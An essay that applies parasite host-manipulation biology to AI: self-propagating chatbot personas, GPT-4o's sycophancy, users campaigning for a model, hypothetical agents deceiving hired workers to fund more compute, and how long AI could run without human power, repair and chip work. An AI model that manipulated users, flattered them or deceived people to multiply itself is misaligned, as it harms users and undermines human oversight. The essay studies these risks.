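A helpful partner can become a parasite just by growing too numerous, even if neither species changes its behaviour. Other parasites change what their hosts do, and so gain food, shelter or a way to reach the next host. Biologists call this host manipulation. The term means that parasites with this effect have left more offspring than parasites without it and, like "cheat", it does not imply intention.

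Manipulating a host lets a parasite get what it needs even if it can do very little for itself. A fungus cannot walk to a good place to release its spores, but an infected ant can carry it there. AI systems also rely on others for physical work, and they are good at producing language that influences people. Some writers have therefore asked whether certain chatbots already live off their users in a similar way.

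### An ant, a caterpillar and a wolf

*Ophiocordyceps* fungi infect carpenter ants. According to *Fungi That Infect Insects*, an infected ant wanders alone, climbs to about 25 cm above the soil and bites into a leaf or twig, usually between 11 am and 2 pm. It dies there, and the fungus grows out of its head. Healthy ants attack infected nestmates, which can prevent the fungus from forming spores, so *Mechanisms behind the Madness* suggests that straying from the colony helps the fungus survive. Biting the leaf or twig does nothing for the ant. *Long-Term Disease Dynamics for a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies* points out that uninfected ants do not die attached to leaves.

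The wasp *Glyptapanteles* lays up to 80 eggs in a young caterpillar. The larvae feed inside it, cut their way out and spin cocoons beside it. The caterpillar is still alive, but it stops eating, stands by the cocoons and strikes at approaching insects with its head. The adult wasps emerge about a week later, and the caterpillar dies soon after.

Grosman, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Parasitoid Increases Survival of Its Pupae by Inducing Hosts to Fight Predators*, put predatory stinkbugs on twigs with these caterpillars. Seventeen of 19 infected caterpillars lashed out at the bug, compared with one of 20 uninfected ones. In guava plantations, the researchers removed the caterpillar from some batches of cocoons, and the unguarded pupae died at twice the rate of guarded ones.

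This is strong evidence of manipulation. The researchers divided each batch of caterpillar eggs and exposed only some of the young to wasps, so the wasps could not have picked out unusually aggressive caterpillars. Guarding also cannot benefit the caterpillar, which never lives to reproduce. How the wasps cause the behaviour is less clear, but *Is direct bodyguard manipulation a parasitoid-induced stress sleep?* raises the possibility that the caterpillar is in a sleep-like state brought on by stress.

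The evidence is weaker for *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that infects many animals but reproduces sexually only in cats. Some experiments found that infected rodents lose their aversion to the smell of cats, which would help the parasite reach its final host. *Pandora's Box*, a short commentary, describes the rodent evidence as inconsistent. It also mentions that infected hyenas in Kenya were more likely to fall prey to lions, which are also cats.

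The commentary mainly discusses *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore*, a study of 229 wolves in Yellowstone National Park, where cougars carry the parasite. Infected wolves had 11 times the odds of leaving their pack and 46 times the odds of leading one. These figures probably sound larger than they are, because they compare odds rather than probabilities. If 20% of uninfected wolves became leaders, 46 times the odds would mean that 92% of infected wolves did, which is 4.6 times the proportion.

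The researchers controlled for sex, age and whether a wolf lived in the north of the park. But they could not infect wolves at random, and *Toxoplasma gondii in Wild Cervids and Wild Canids* warns that habitat or contact with cougars might explain the association between infection and boldness. Bold wolves may also be infected more often because they meet more cougars. The study looked at deaths caused by people and other wolves, so it does not show that boldness helps the parasite reach a cat.

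### How manipulation helps a parasite spread

Many parasitic worms grow in a prey animal and breed in the predator that eats it. *Parasite transmission between trophic levels stabilizes predator–prey interaction* (Rogawa, Ogata and Mougi, 2018) models this with a factor $m$, the rate at which predators catch infected prey divided by the rate at which they catch uninfected prey.

Their equations imply a reproduction number, $R$. This is the average number of predators that one infected predator goes on to infect, by way of the prey, while the parasite is still rare. If every predator that eats infected prey becomes infected, it is

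$$R = \frac{\beta vX}{c}\times\frac{maY}{d+maY}$$

The first fraction is the number of prey that one infected predator infects in its lifetime. It depends on the number of prey, $X$, the rate at which the predator sheds parasites, $v$, the rate at which those parasites infect prey, $\beta$, and the predator's death rate, $c$. The second fraction is the chance that an infected prey animal is eaten by a predator before it dies of something else. Here $Y$ is the number of predators, $a$ is the rate at which each catches uninfected prey, and $d$ is the infected prey's death rate from other causes.

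Suppose an infected predator infects three prey, with $aY = 0.1$ and $d = 0.3$.

| Manipulation factor, $m$ | Chance that a predator eats the infected prey | Reproduction number, $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 77% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 91% | 2.7 |

The parasite spreads only if $R$ is above 1, so in this example $m$ must be greater than 1.5. Further manipulation helps less and less, because $R$ cannot exceed 3 even if predators eat every infected animal. Andrew Dobson concluded in 1988 that stronger manipulation makes a parasite more likely to invade, according to *Ecological consequences of manipulative parasites* (Lafferty and Kuris, 2012).

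Field data give a rough estimate of $m$. Lafferty (1992), in *Foraging on Prey that are Modified by Parasites*, uses the example of oystercatchers, shorebirds that eat snails called dogwhelks. Flatworms infected 13% of the dogwhelks the birds ate but only 5% of those on the shore, which gives a factor of $(13/87)/(5/95)$, or 2.8. This could overstate the effect of infection if older, larger snails carry more worms and the birds prefer large snails. In eight studies that Dobson reviewed, the factor ranged from 1.62 to 7.5.

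Killifish with flatworms on their brains are about 30 times as likely to be eaten as uninfected ones, the largest increase that Lafferty and Kuris cite. In an aquarium, infected fish made conspicuous movements only four times as often as uninfected fish, so a modest change in behaviour can greatly increase the risk of being eaten. An infected fish carries 1,400 worms on average, so if their effects multiply, each worm needs to raise the risk by only 0.25% to produce a 30-fold increase.

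Manipulation also affects host numbers. In Lafferty's simulations, stronger manipulation left fewer prey and somewhat more predators. In Rogawa and colleagues' model, its effect on oscillations in host numbers depended on whether infected predators could breed. If they could, the extra prey they caught soon led to more predators, which limited the prey's growth, and strong manipulation damped oscillations that the parasite would otherwise have caused. If they were sterile, the prey could increase for longer before predator numbers caught up, and manipulation made oscillations more likely. Rogawa and colleagues know of no parasite of this type that sterilises the predator, so the damping effect may be more common.

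### When a parasite needs its host alive

A parasite that spreads only from living hosts does badly if it kills them quickly. Let $x$ measure how heavily it exploits its host. Suppose it infects new hosts at a rate of $x/(1+x)$, which levels off, while the host's death rate is $0.1 + 0.1x$. Dividing the first by the second gives the reproduction number:

$$R = \frac{10x}{(1+x)^2}$$

This is 1.6 at $x = 0.25$, peaks at 2.5 when $x = 1$, and falls back to 1.6 at $x = 4$. At $x = 9$ it is 0.9, and the parasite dies out. Natural selection therefore favours moderate exploitation, although even at $x = 1$ an infected host lives half as long as an uninfected one.

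These parasites limit the harm they do to a host only for as long as they need it. The fungus *Massospora* releases its spores from living cicadas, so it has to leave them able to move around even as it ruptures their abdomens. *Ophiocordyceps* needs its ant only until the ant has bitten into a leaf. The wasp larvae need the caterpillar for about a week after they finish feeding on it, and it survives for about that long.

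A worm that is too young to infect its next host dies if a predator eats its current one. Theory therefore predicts that young worms will make their hosts more cautious. Hafer‐Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, combined 207 studies of parasitic worms and found that young worms had no clear effect on their hosts' risk-taking in either direction (0.08 standard deviations). Worms that were ready to infect the next host increased risk-taking by 0.72 standard deviations on average, so a typical host of these worms took more risks than about 76% of uninfected hosts.

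### Manipulation or a side effect of illness?

Sick animals behave oddly for many reasons. An infected fish may feed in the open, where predators can see it, because the parasite uses up its energy and makes it hungrier. *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites* points out that if hunger alone produced the best behaviour for the parasite, natural selection would not favour any further manipulation.

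Experimenters can first check that infection causes the behaviour by choosing at random which animals to infect. In Hafer‐Hahmann's data, mature worms had an effect of 0.85 standard deviations in naturally infected hosts but only 0.47 in experimentally infected ones, perhaps because animals that take risks also pick up more parasites. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, a sign that researchers and journals had published striking results and left out others.

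The next step is to test whether the behaviour helps the parasite in the wild, as Grosman and colleagues did by removing the guards. A change is also more likely to be an adaptation if it begins when the parasite is ready to move on, rather than at infection. Heredity is the most direct evidence, because manipulation can evolve only if parasites inherit differences in how strongly they affect their hosts. Hafer‐Hahmann cites an experiment in which manipulation changed quickly under artificial selection.

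Finally, a harmless object might produce the same behaviour as a parasite. The insect *Xenos vesparum* lives in paper wasps, and infected workers desert their nests and gather in places where the parasite can mate. In *Zombies without puppeteers* (Starks, 2026), researchers put a 2 mm piece of sterile nylon into the abdomens of 13 uninfected workers. Six of them deserted their nests, compared with one of 13 workers that were handled but not implanted. With so few wasps, chance could produce a difference this large about 7% of the time.

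Some healthy females of this wasp species also leave their nests and spend the winter in groups. Starks therefore suggests that infection sets off a response the wasp already has, and that biologists should assume this until they have evidence of a specific signal from the parasite. Starks proposes comparing implants with simple puncture wounds and injecting wasps with extracts of the parasite. The parasite benefits from the wasp's behaviour either way, but only a specific signal would show that the parasite had evolved a means of control.

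### Chatbot personas and the texts their users spread

Biologists can ask of any supposed parasite what gets copied, whether the host's behaviour increases the copying, and whether the host is worse off. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) is the best-known attempt to apply the idea of parasitism to chatbots. Lopez read posts from at least hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, by people who believed that their chatbot had awakened. The chatbots had taken on personas, or lasting characters, that wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness.

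Many of these users shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", often at the chatbot's suggestion. These are files that preserve a persona so that users can restore it later or move it to another company's model. Some users posted manifestos with the stated aim of getting these ideas into the training data of future models.

Lopez regards the persona as the parasite. Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the parasite is the pattern of text and that the persona is more like a symptom. Douglas's view seems better, because the text is what passes from one conversation to the next. His view also implies that a kind and sincere persona doesn't prove safety, since the text that produces it could still spread at users' expense.

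Seeds do seem to copy something, since about half of the few that Lopez tried on ChatGPT 5 produced a persona of the right kind. Whether they can sustain an outbreak depends on their reproduction number. Suppose 200 people read a seed, 2% of them try it and half of those attempts work. That makes two new personas, so the seed keeps spreading only if, on average, more than half of the users with new personas post seeds that reach as many readers. Nobody seems to have measured these fractions.

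Lopez judged that most of the relationships harmed the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but that some were benign. The reported effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. This is an informed impression without a comparison group. Lopez also found the cases through public posts, which leaves out people whose personas never led them to post and who may well have fared better. The people most affected tended to use psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, to have a mental illness or brain injury, or to be interested in mysticism. Some of them might have developed similar beliefs without a chatbot, just as bold wolves might be more likely to catch *Toxoplasma* in the first place.

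Douglas uses the trade-off between harm and transmission to predict which texts should be the most harmful.

| How the text spreads | What it needs from the user | Harm Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| Through a long private relationship | Weeks or months of conversation | Low |
| Through posts to other people | Enough health to keep posting | Higher |
| Through the training data of later models | One upload | Highest |
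| Directly between AI systems | Nothing | Uncertain, since sparing people brings no advantage |

If this is right, companion chatbots should be less harmful than personas that get people to campaign online. But the first route still favours personas that take up as much of a user's time as possible while leaving the user able to continue. Lopez was surprised to find that sexual or romantic role-play did not make people more likely to develop the spiral personas, although many relationships with these personas later became romantic.

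Douglas also predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, some suited to long relationships and others to rapid posting. If the personas still looked alike in late 2026 and attracted the same kinds of people, Douglas would take that as evidence against strong selection. This is a fair test, but few generations may have passed by then if the personas remained rare. Passages can also move freely between texts, which could prevent separate strains from forming.

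### A single source could explain the outbreak

The timing of the cases suggests that contagion did not start them. Lopez found almost none before January 2025, a few over the next few months and then a sudden burst at the beginning of April, among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A burst is more typical of a common source, such as a contaminated well, than of spread from person to person, which usually builds up gradually. Lopez mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, and believes that GPT-4o was practically the only model to produce these personas without prompting. Seeds and spores may have spread the personas further, but thousands of people talking to the same model could have met similar ones without seeing a seed.

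GPT-4o may have produced vague spiritual text because companies want their chatbots to be popular. One reader of Douglas's post argued that a model trained to maximise engagement or approval would quickly learn to write this way whenever a conversation moved in that direction, because some users find it very engaging. The company's training would then select for such text, much as a breeder selects for traits, and the text would not need to pass between users.

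*the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay partly drafted with AI, says that OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 even though the company's safety team had found it excessively sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree with users). It also says that people who tried that version came back more often. If so, flattery helped the version become widely used, while harming users who acted on false praise. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after complaints, so selection by the company can also work against flattery.

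In a comment on Lopez's post, a reader suggested that people who spread these texts believe they are helping fellow sentient beings, and that this is misguided altruism rather than parasitism. A host can help a parasite willingly, so this motive does not rule out parasitism. It does affect whether the user loses anything, since someone who gives up evenings for a cause may not count them as a loss, unless the cause rests on a false belief that the chatbot encouraged.

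An experiment could separate these explanations. Companies routinely test different versions of a chatbot on randomly chosen users, so they could compare a version that encourages such personas with one that does not, and measure how much users post, how they sleep and what they believe. Researchers could also check whether new cases are as common among people who have never seen a seed as among people who have. If they are, contagion would explain little.

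### Users who campaign for a model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers within days after many users objected, and retired it there in February 2026. Here the model itself is copied, since each day in service means more running instances. The users' objections increased the copying, at least for some months.

Yet attachment alone could account for the protest. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, customers complained and the company brought the old one back within three months, even though a soft drink cannot persuade people to defend it. This comparison plays the same role as the nylon implant did for the wasps, because it shows that people will campaign for a product without being manipulated.

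The GPT-4o campaign would look more like manipulation if the model had encouraged it. According to the essay on OpenAI, some users sent the company's employees messages the model had written. The model may have prompted the protest, or protesters may only have asked it to write for them. The order of events in their chat logs would show which. It is also unclear whether the protesters were worse off for keeping GPT-4o. Some may have stayed in a harmful relationship longer, while others kept a tool they liked.

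### Help that AI systems pay for

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have begun to pay people for physical work. Most of these payments are unrelated to copying the agent. Hiring someone to photograph a building for the agent's owner, for example, leads to more running instances only in so far as a useful agent attracts more customers. The worker earns a wage and can refuse the job, so the arrangement is more like a plant trading nectar for pollination than a parasite manipulating its host.

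The answer changes if the work or the profit keeps the agent running. Suppose an agent pays a person $20 for a task that earns $50, and its owner lets it spend the remaining $30 on computing. The agent can then run more instances of itself, and both sides still gain. The worker loses only if the agent misleads them about the job, its risks or the pay.

However, if the agent could get the same work for free by inventing a sympathetic story, it would have $50 to spend on computing instead of $30. Agents that did this would multiply faster than honest ones unless workers or owners discovered the deception and stopped dealing with them. Plants protect themselves in the same way against bacteria that fix no nitrogen. Researchers could test for this tendency by giving agents tasks that require a person, gradually cutting the agents' budgets, and recording whether they begin to deceive the people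 they hire.

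## What AI systems need people to do

Most of the people who keep AI systems running work for utilities, data-centre operators, chip makers, mines and freight companies, and few ever take a job from an AI agent. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, argued that an AI system that killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because it would lose the work these people do. People run the power plants and replace broken parts of the grid. GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years, and the supply chain that makes new ones is among the most complicated ever created. Only a few firms can do each step, and much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads.

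Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, asks when this dependence would end. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it has enough machines and industry to keep running and multiplying with no humans left. Her list of requirements also includes buildings, quartz mines, silicon wafers and lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto the wafers.

These services would fail at very different speeds. Suppose that all human work stopped tomorrow but every machine stayed intact.

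### Electricity

Without people, electric power would probably fail first. A grid has to match supply to demand every second. Automatic controls make most of the adjustments, but people schedule the plants, bring in fuel and clear faults. Gas plants draw their fuel from pipelines and store little on site. Coal plants often store enough fuel for weeks or longer, but crews have to move it to the boilers. A nuclear reactor can run for more than a year between refuellings, but its safety systems would shut it down if something went wrong. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel, but most would disconnect if the grid around them collapsed.

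Neither Heninger nor Cotra estimates how long all this would last. Judging from how grids work, a widespread blackout within days seems likely, because a fault that nobody responds to can spread, and people have to restart a dead grid section by section. Backup generators at data centres usually have enough diesel for a day or a few days.

Some data centres have their own power stations. At Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, a developer expected more than 100 permanent jobs, including turbine operators, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Generating power on site still requires operators, but they work at the data centre instead of the utility.

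A grid that survived the first weeks would still lose equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and customers, are especially hard to replace. In the second quarter of 2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 143 weeks for one that connects a generator to the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. By May 2026 the wait for high-capacity units was as long as four years, pv magazine (2026) reported.

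Most of the wait for a new transformer is time spent in a queue. The average wait was only about 50 weeks in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, and demand for generator transformers has since risen sharply. Lead times therefore overstate how long a transformer takes to build, but they do suggest that spare units are scarce, so a grid without factories to supply it would soon depend on the transformers its utilities had in storage.

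### Cooling

A server that loses its cooling has to slow down or shut off within minutes, but nobody seems to have measured how long a cooling plant would run unattended. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a training job that Meta ran on about 32,000 GPUs. Cooling caused only two of them, but technicians were maintaining the cooling system, and a broken pump can stop many servers at once.

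Microsoft's Project Natick came closer to testing whether servers can run without people. It sealed 864 servers in a nitrogen-filled steel cylinder and left them on the seabed off Orkney for two years. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. One suggested reason is that nobody was there to bump servers or accidentally pull out cables. Natick had cold seawater for cooling, power from the shore and no GPUs, so its conditions were close to a best case.

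### Failed chips, drives and cables

Large training runs provide the best record of hardware failures, because thousands of processors work in sync and one fault can stop them all. The table compares two runs at Meta with a smaller cluster of newer chips described in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

| Cluster | GPUs | Interruptions or failures | Per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
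| Meta, Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.8 |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 678 | 2.3 |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 4.9 |

The Llama 3 rate assumes eight GPUs per server, and Lablup counted some faults that only slowed a machine down.

Even reliable parts fail often at this scale. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. At that rate, one of 100,000 links would fail about every 26 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure of some kind every 18 minutes in a job of that size.

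Most of these failures delay work but do not destroy hardware. Software can often remove the faulty server, bring in a spare and restart the job from a saved copy. People then have to repair the faulty server, or the spares run out. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that each machine at Google has more than 100 replaceable parts. Software now diagnoses 94% of cases for servers with Nvidia's H100 GPUs and 83% for one type of Google's own AI chip, the TPU. A technician then reconnects or swaps the part, and experts take the cases that software cannot resolve.

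The number of machines that would be lost without repairs is less certain. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If no failed machine came back, half the machines would be gone after 13 to 34 months. The Meta job gives a similar lower limit. Hardware caused 78% of its interruptions, and if each had permanently removed a server, half the servers would have been gone in about 13 months.

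The losses would probably slow after that, because a few bad machines cause many of the faults. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. An AI system that needed only a tenth of the original hardware could last nearly four years at IBM's higher rate and more than nine at the lower one, if power and cooling continued.

Training an AI system depends on repair more than ordinary use does. When thousands of servers answer users' questions separately, a failed server removes only its own share of the capacity, but one failure can stop an entire tightly synchronised training job. Salpekar and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the other groups of GPUs continue while one group recovers. They estimate that this raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80% on 100,000 GPUs. Each failure then wastes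 less time, but someone still has to replace the failed parts.

### How many people a data centre employs

Data centres employ few people on site. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that it employed 325 people across all its Texas data centres and expected to have 791 employees and contractors there by the end of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, extrapolated from Virginia to estimate that as few as 23,000 people held permanent data-centre jobs in the United States in 2024. Its figures work out to about 1.5 workers per megawatt. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which draws roughly 150 megawatts by Teague and colleagues' estimate, would need about 225 people.

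Oracle (2026) says that its sites typically employ more than a thousand people as they grow. Companies seeking local support have reason to emphasise jobs, and campaigners have reason to play them down. Brookings reports that large projects often promise from dozens to a few hundred permanent jobs, which is closer to the lower figures.

Small teams can still be hard to fill. More than half of the operators in the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* had trouble finding qualified candidates. Electrical specialists and junior operations staff were the scarcest, according to Denise Dubie's report on the survey.

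### How long a chip lasts

Heninger estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, while other estimates range from much shorter to somewhat longer. The longest detailed record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs over nearly seven years and finds that 22% had one of the two main types of failure. Cooling greatly affected survival. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that, in the best-cooled cages, more than 90% of the GPUs in the lowest positions survived six years, compared with just over 60% in the highest.

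Newer chips run hotter. SHINE's *AI's US$400b problem* cites a 9% annual failure rate from Meta's work on Llama, and critics who expect AI chips to last only two or three years. If 9% of the remaining GPUs failed each year, 62% would survive five years and 52% seven.

Meta's later job suggests a lower rate. Faults in the GPUs' own memory or computing circuits caused 213 of its 678 interruptions. With eight GPUs per server, that comes to about 3% of GPUs a year, or somewhat more because some faults in another category also involved GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to removing malfunctioning GPUs quickly.

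Owners therefore seem to replace a typical GPU after five to seven years, before it physically wears out. Meta assumes in its accounts that most of its servers last 5.5 years, according to Hudson Labs. Amazon cut its figure for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why owners replace chips that still work. New chips do more computing per watt, so an owner with a limited power supply gains by scrapping old ones.

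That reason would disappear if nobody made new chips. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in constant use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which came out in 2020. But a chip can outlast the machine around it. At a failure rate of 9% a year, more than half of all eight-GPU servers would have at least one failed GPU within a year, and someone would have to combine the working parts. The H100 and later designs have not been in service long enough for anyone to know how many will survive seven years.

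### Making more chips

Chip factories would stop soon after their staff left, but data centres could run for years on the chips they already had. Chip production is the service whose loss would take longest to affect AI systems, and it is probably also the hardest to restore.

It is also the most concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and Cotra calls it the bottleneck in their production. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the finest circuits. ASML relies on specialised suppliers of its own.

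In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine working. Lee says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view, but Heninger similarly notes that other organisations have found this local expertise difficult to copy.

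If mining and transport stopped, missed fuel deliveries would affect power plants within days or weeks, while chip factories would need new quartz and metals only if they were still running. Workers would also be needed in many places. Lee points out that if an essential mineral comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He guesses that sustaining an AI-run society would take tens of millions of people, but says the number could be millions or hundreds of millions.

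A better estimate would have to separate the work that supports AI from the work that feeds, houses and transports everyone else. It would also need the number of people who run a leading chip factory and the delivery time for a lithography machine. Heninger, Cotra and Lee give neither figure.

### The dependence in the models' terms

In the equations for plants with many pollinators, the help from different partners adds up, so more visits from one bee can make up for fewer from another. Power, cooling and working servers can't replace one another in this way. Running capacity, $C$, is closer to the smallest of the three:

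$$C = \min(C_{\text{power}},\ C_{\text{cooling}},\ C_{\text{servers}})$$

If 60% of the servers work and all of them have power and cooling, capacity is 60%. If the power fails, capacity is zero, no matter how many chips are in storage.

AI's growth rate without people, $r$, therefore depends on whichever service fails fastest. If only the supply of new GPUs stopped, $r$ would be between about −0.03 and −0.09 per year. If repairs stopped as well, it would be between −0.24 and −0.62, based on IBM's failure rates. If the grid failed, most capacity would disappear within days. All these rates are negative, so AI systems are currently obligate partners of people.

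The benefit of repair work levels off. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that 97.53% of equipment in space would be available if repairs took 90 days, 99.18% if they took 30, 99.81% if they took seven and 99.973% if they took one. These figures match a formula in which the share out of service equals the failure rate times the delay, with one failure per unit every ten years. Cutting the delay from 90 days to 30 adds 1.65 percentage points, but cutting it from seven days to one adds only 0.16. Without repairs, the losses would build up year after year.

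Spare machines can temporarily replace some of this work. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) estimate that large clusters need 5–20% extra capacity to handle GPU failures. Their data also include a memory error that persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

| Human service | When its loss would reduce AI capacity | Suppliers | Hardest part to replace |
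|---|---|---|---|
| Running grids and delivering fuel | Probably days | Many | Both hands and expertise |
| Maintaining cooling | Unknown, then within minutes of a breakdown | Many | Mostly hands |
| Replacing failed parts | Months to a few years | Many | Mostly hands |
| Making advanced chips | Years | Mainly TSMC | Expertise |
| Making the finest lithography machines | Years, once chip factories need new ones or repairs | ASML | Expertise |

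The first two services are strictly necessary at every moment. AI systems could run for a time without the others but could not persist.

The table also shows a problem with treating humanity as a single partner whose help rises with its numbers. Data centre operators who lost their technicians could train others, but losing a few thousand engineers in Taiwan and the Netherlands could halt production of advanced chips even if billions of people remained.

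## How soon machines could do that work themselves

AI systems would stop being obligate partners of people if machines could run the power grids, repair the servers and make the chips. Ajeya Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years.

### Cotra's milestone

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone, meaning AI that could keep running and multiplying without people. One reason was that people kept arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" already existed without agreeing on what the term meant.

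If robots maintained the existing hardware, AI systems could multiply for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would have to expand their industry. Over the long run, they would also need substitutes for scarce materials, ways to cope with pollution from their industry, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says AI clearly lacks these abilities today.

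An AI system that could run a power station with robots would still depend on people for as long as they did the work. If those people died, the grid might fail before the AI system could build the robots and send them where they were needed.

Cotra expects machines to be put to this work soon after they are able to do it, because AI companies and chip makers would save time and money by automating their own production. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. This seems more plausible for AI laboratories than for electric utilities and mines, which mostly serve other customers. Cotra answers that AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate.

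She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of January 2026. She also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether it exists, because a few people would still be doing odd jobs and it would be unclear whether machines could replace them.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides automation into three stages, based on how much an industry would produce if it lost either its people or its AI systems. The figures in this table are invented to show how the stages differ.

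| Stage | Output with both | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 10 |

Machines reach adequacy when they can just barely produce something on their own, and parity when losing them would do as much damage as losing the people. They reach supremacy when people only get in the way, as in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a strong program.

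No major industry has reached adequacy, according to Cotra. Farms would lose well over 90% of their output without machinery and all of it without people. The losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may already have reached it. She expects parity about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so she thinks automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

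Adequacy in AI production would not make AI self-sufficient. If 9% of chips failed each year, the higher estimate given earlier, and machines working alone could replace only 5%, AI's growth rate without people, $r$, would be −0.04 per year and its capacity would shrink toward zero. Self-sufficiency requires machines to replace what they lose, and supremacy is a much higher threshold.

### Lee's case for a much longer wait

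Lee's median estimate is that AI will become self-sufficient in 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never will at 10 to 20%. In his debate with Cotra, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, he based his argument on his reporting on robots that already worked.

Six years earlier, Lee had watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon. He suspects that making them reliable took more engineering than expected, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profits were small. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects it will take years more for them to replace most ordinary taxis.

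He therefore thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid robot with human abilities, which doesn't exist yet, to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

These examples show that a working machine can take years to become common. But they may be a poor guide to how fast a robot that could do most manual jobs would spread, because it would attract far more investment than a lunch-delivery robot.

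### Hands or brains?

Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but most are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful at once.

Lee puts more weight on the machines' bodies, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick up an object without crushing it. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that could record the touch data needed to train a robot. Robots might be able to use other senses instead, as self-driving cars add radar and lidar (laser ranging) to cameras that see less well than human eyes.

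Some evidence supports Cotra's view. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines for them, for example with bigger knobs.

### Breakdowns

Durability is a harder problem to solve. Lee contrasts a person, who can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. However good its software, a robot that goes back to the factory every week because of a worn elbow motor costs too much for most employers.

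How much robot reliability matters depends on how many robots AI would need. Lee says that if a thousand were enough, AI could use robots that broke down weekly and keep repairing or replacing them. With tens of millions, repairs would become a large industry of their own.

### Know-how in chip plants

Lee used a thought experiment about a chip industry without its staff to suggest that unwritten knowledge could take decades to recover. Cotra gives two reasons to expect AI systems to acquire this knowledge eventually. Companies would profit from training AI on what the engineers do, and more capable systems could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

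Lee questions how profitable it would be to replace the staff of an existing plant, since this would save their wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more plants, because demand for AI chips already strains TSMC. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that the main obstacle is teaching new staff elsewhere what Taiwanese engineers know. If so, companies would have a strong reason to capture that expertise in software, which partly supports Cotra. But they would have to train the software while the engineers were still there to learn from.

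### Rare jobs in scattered places

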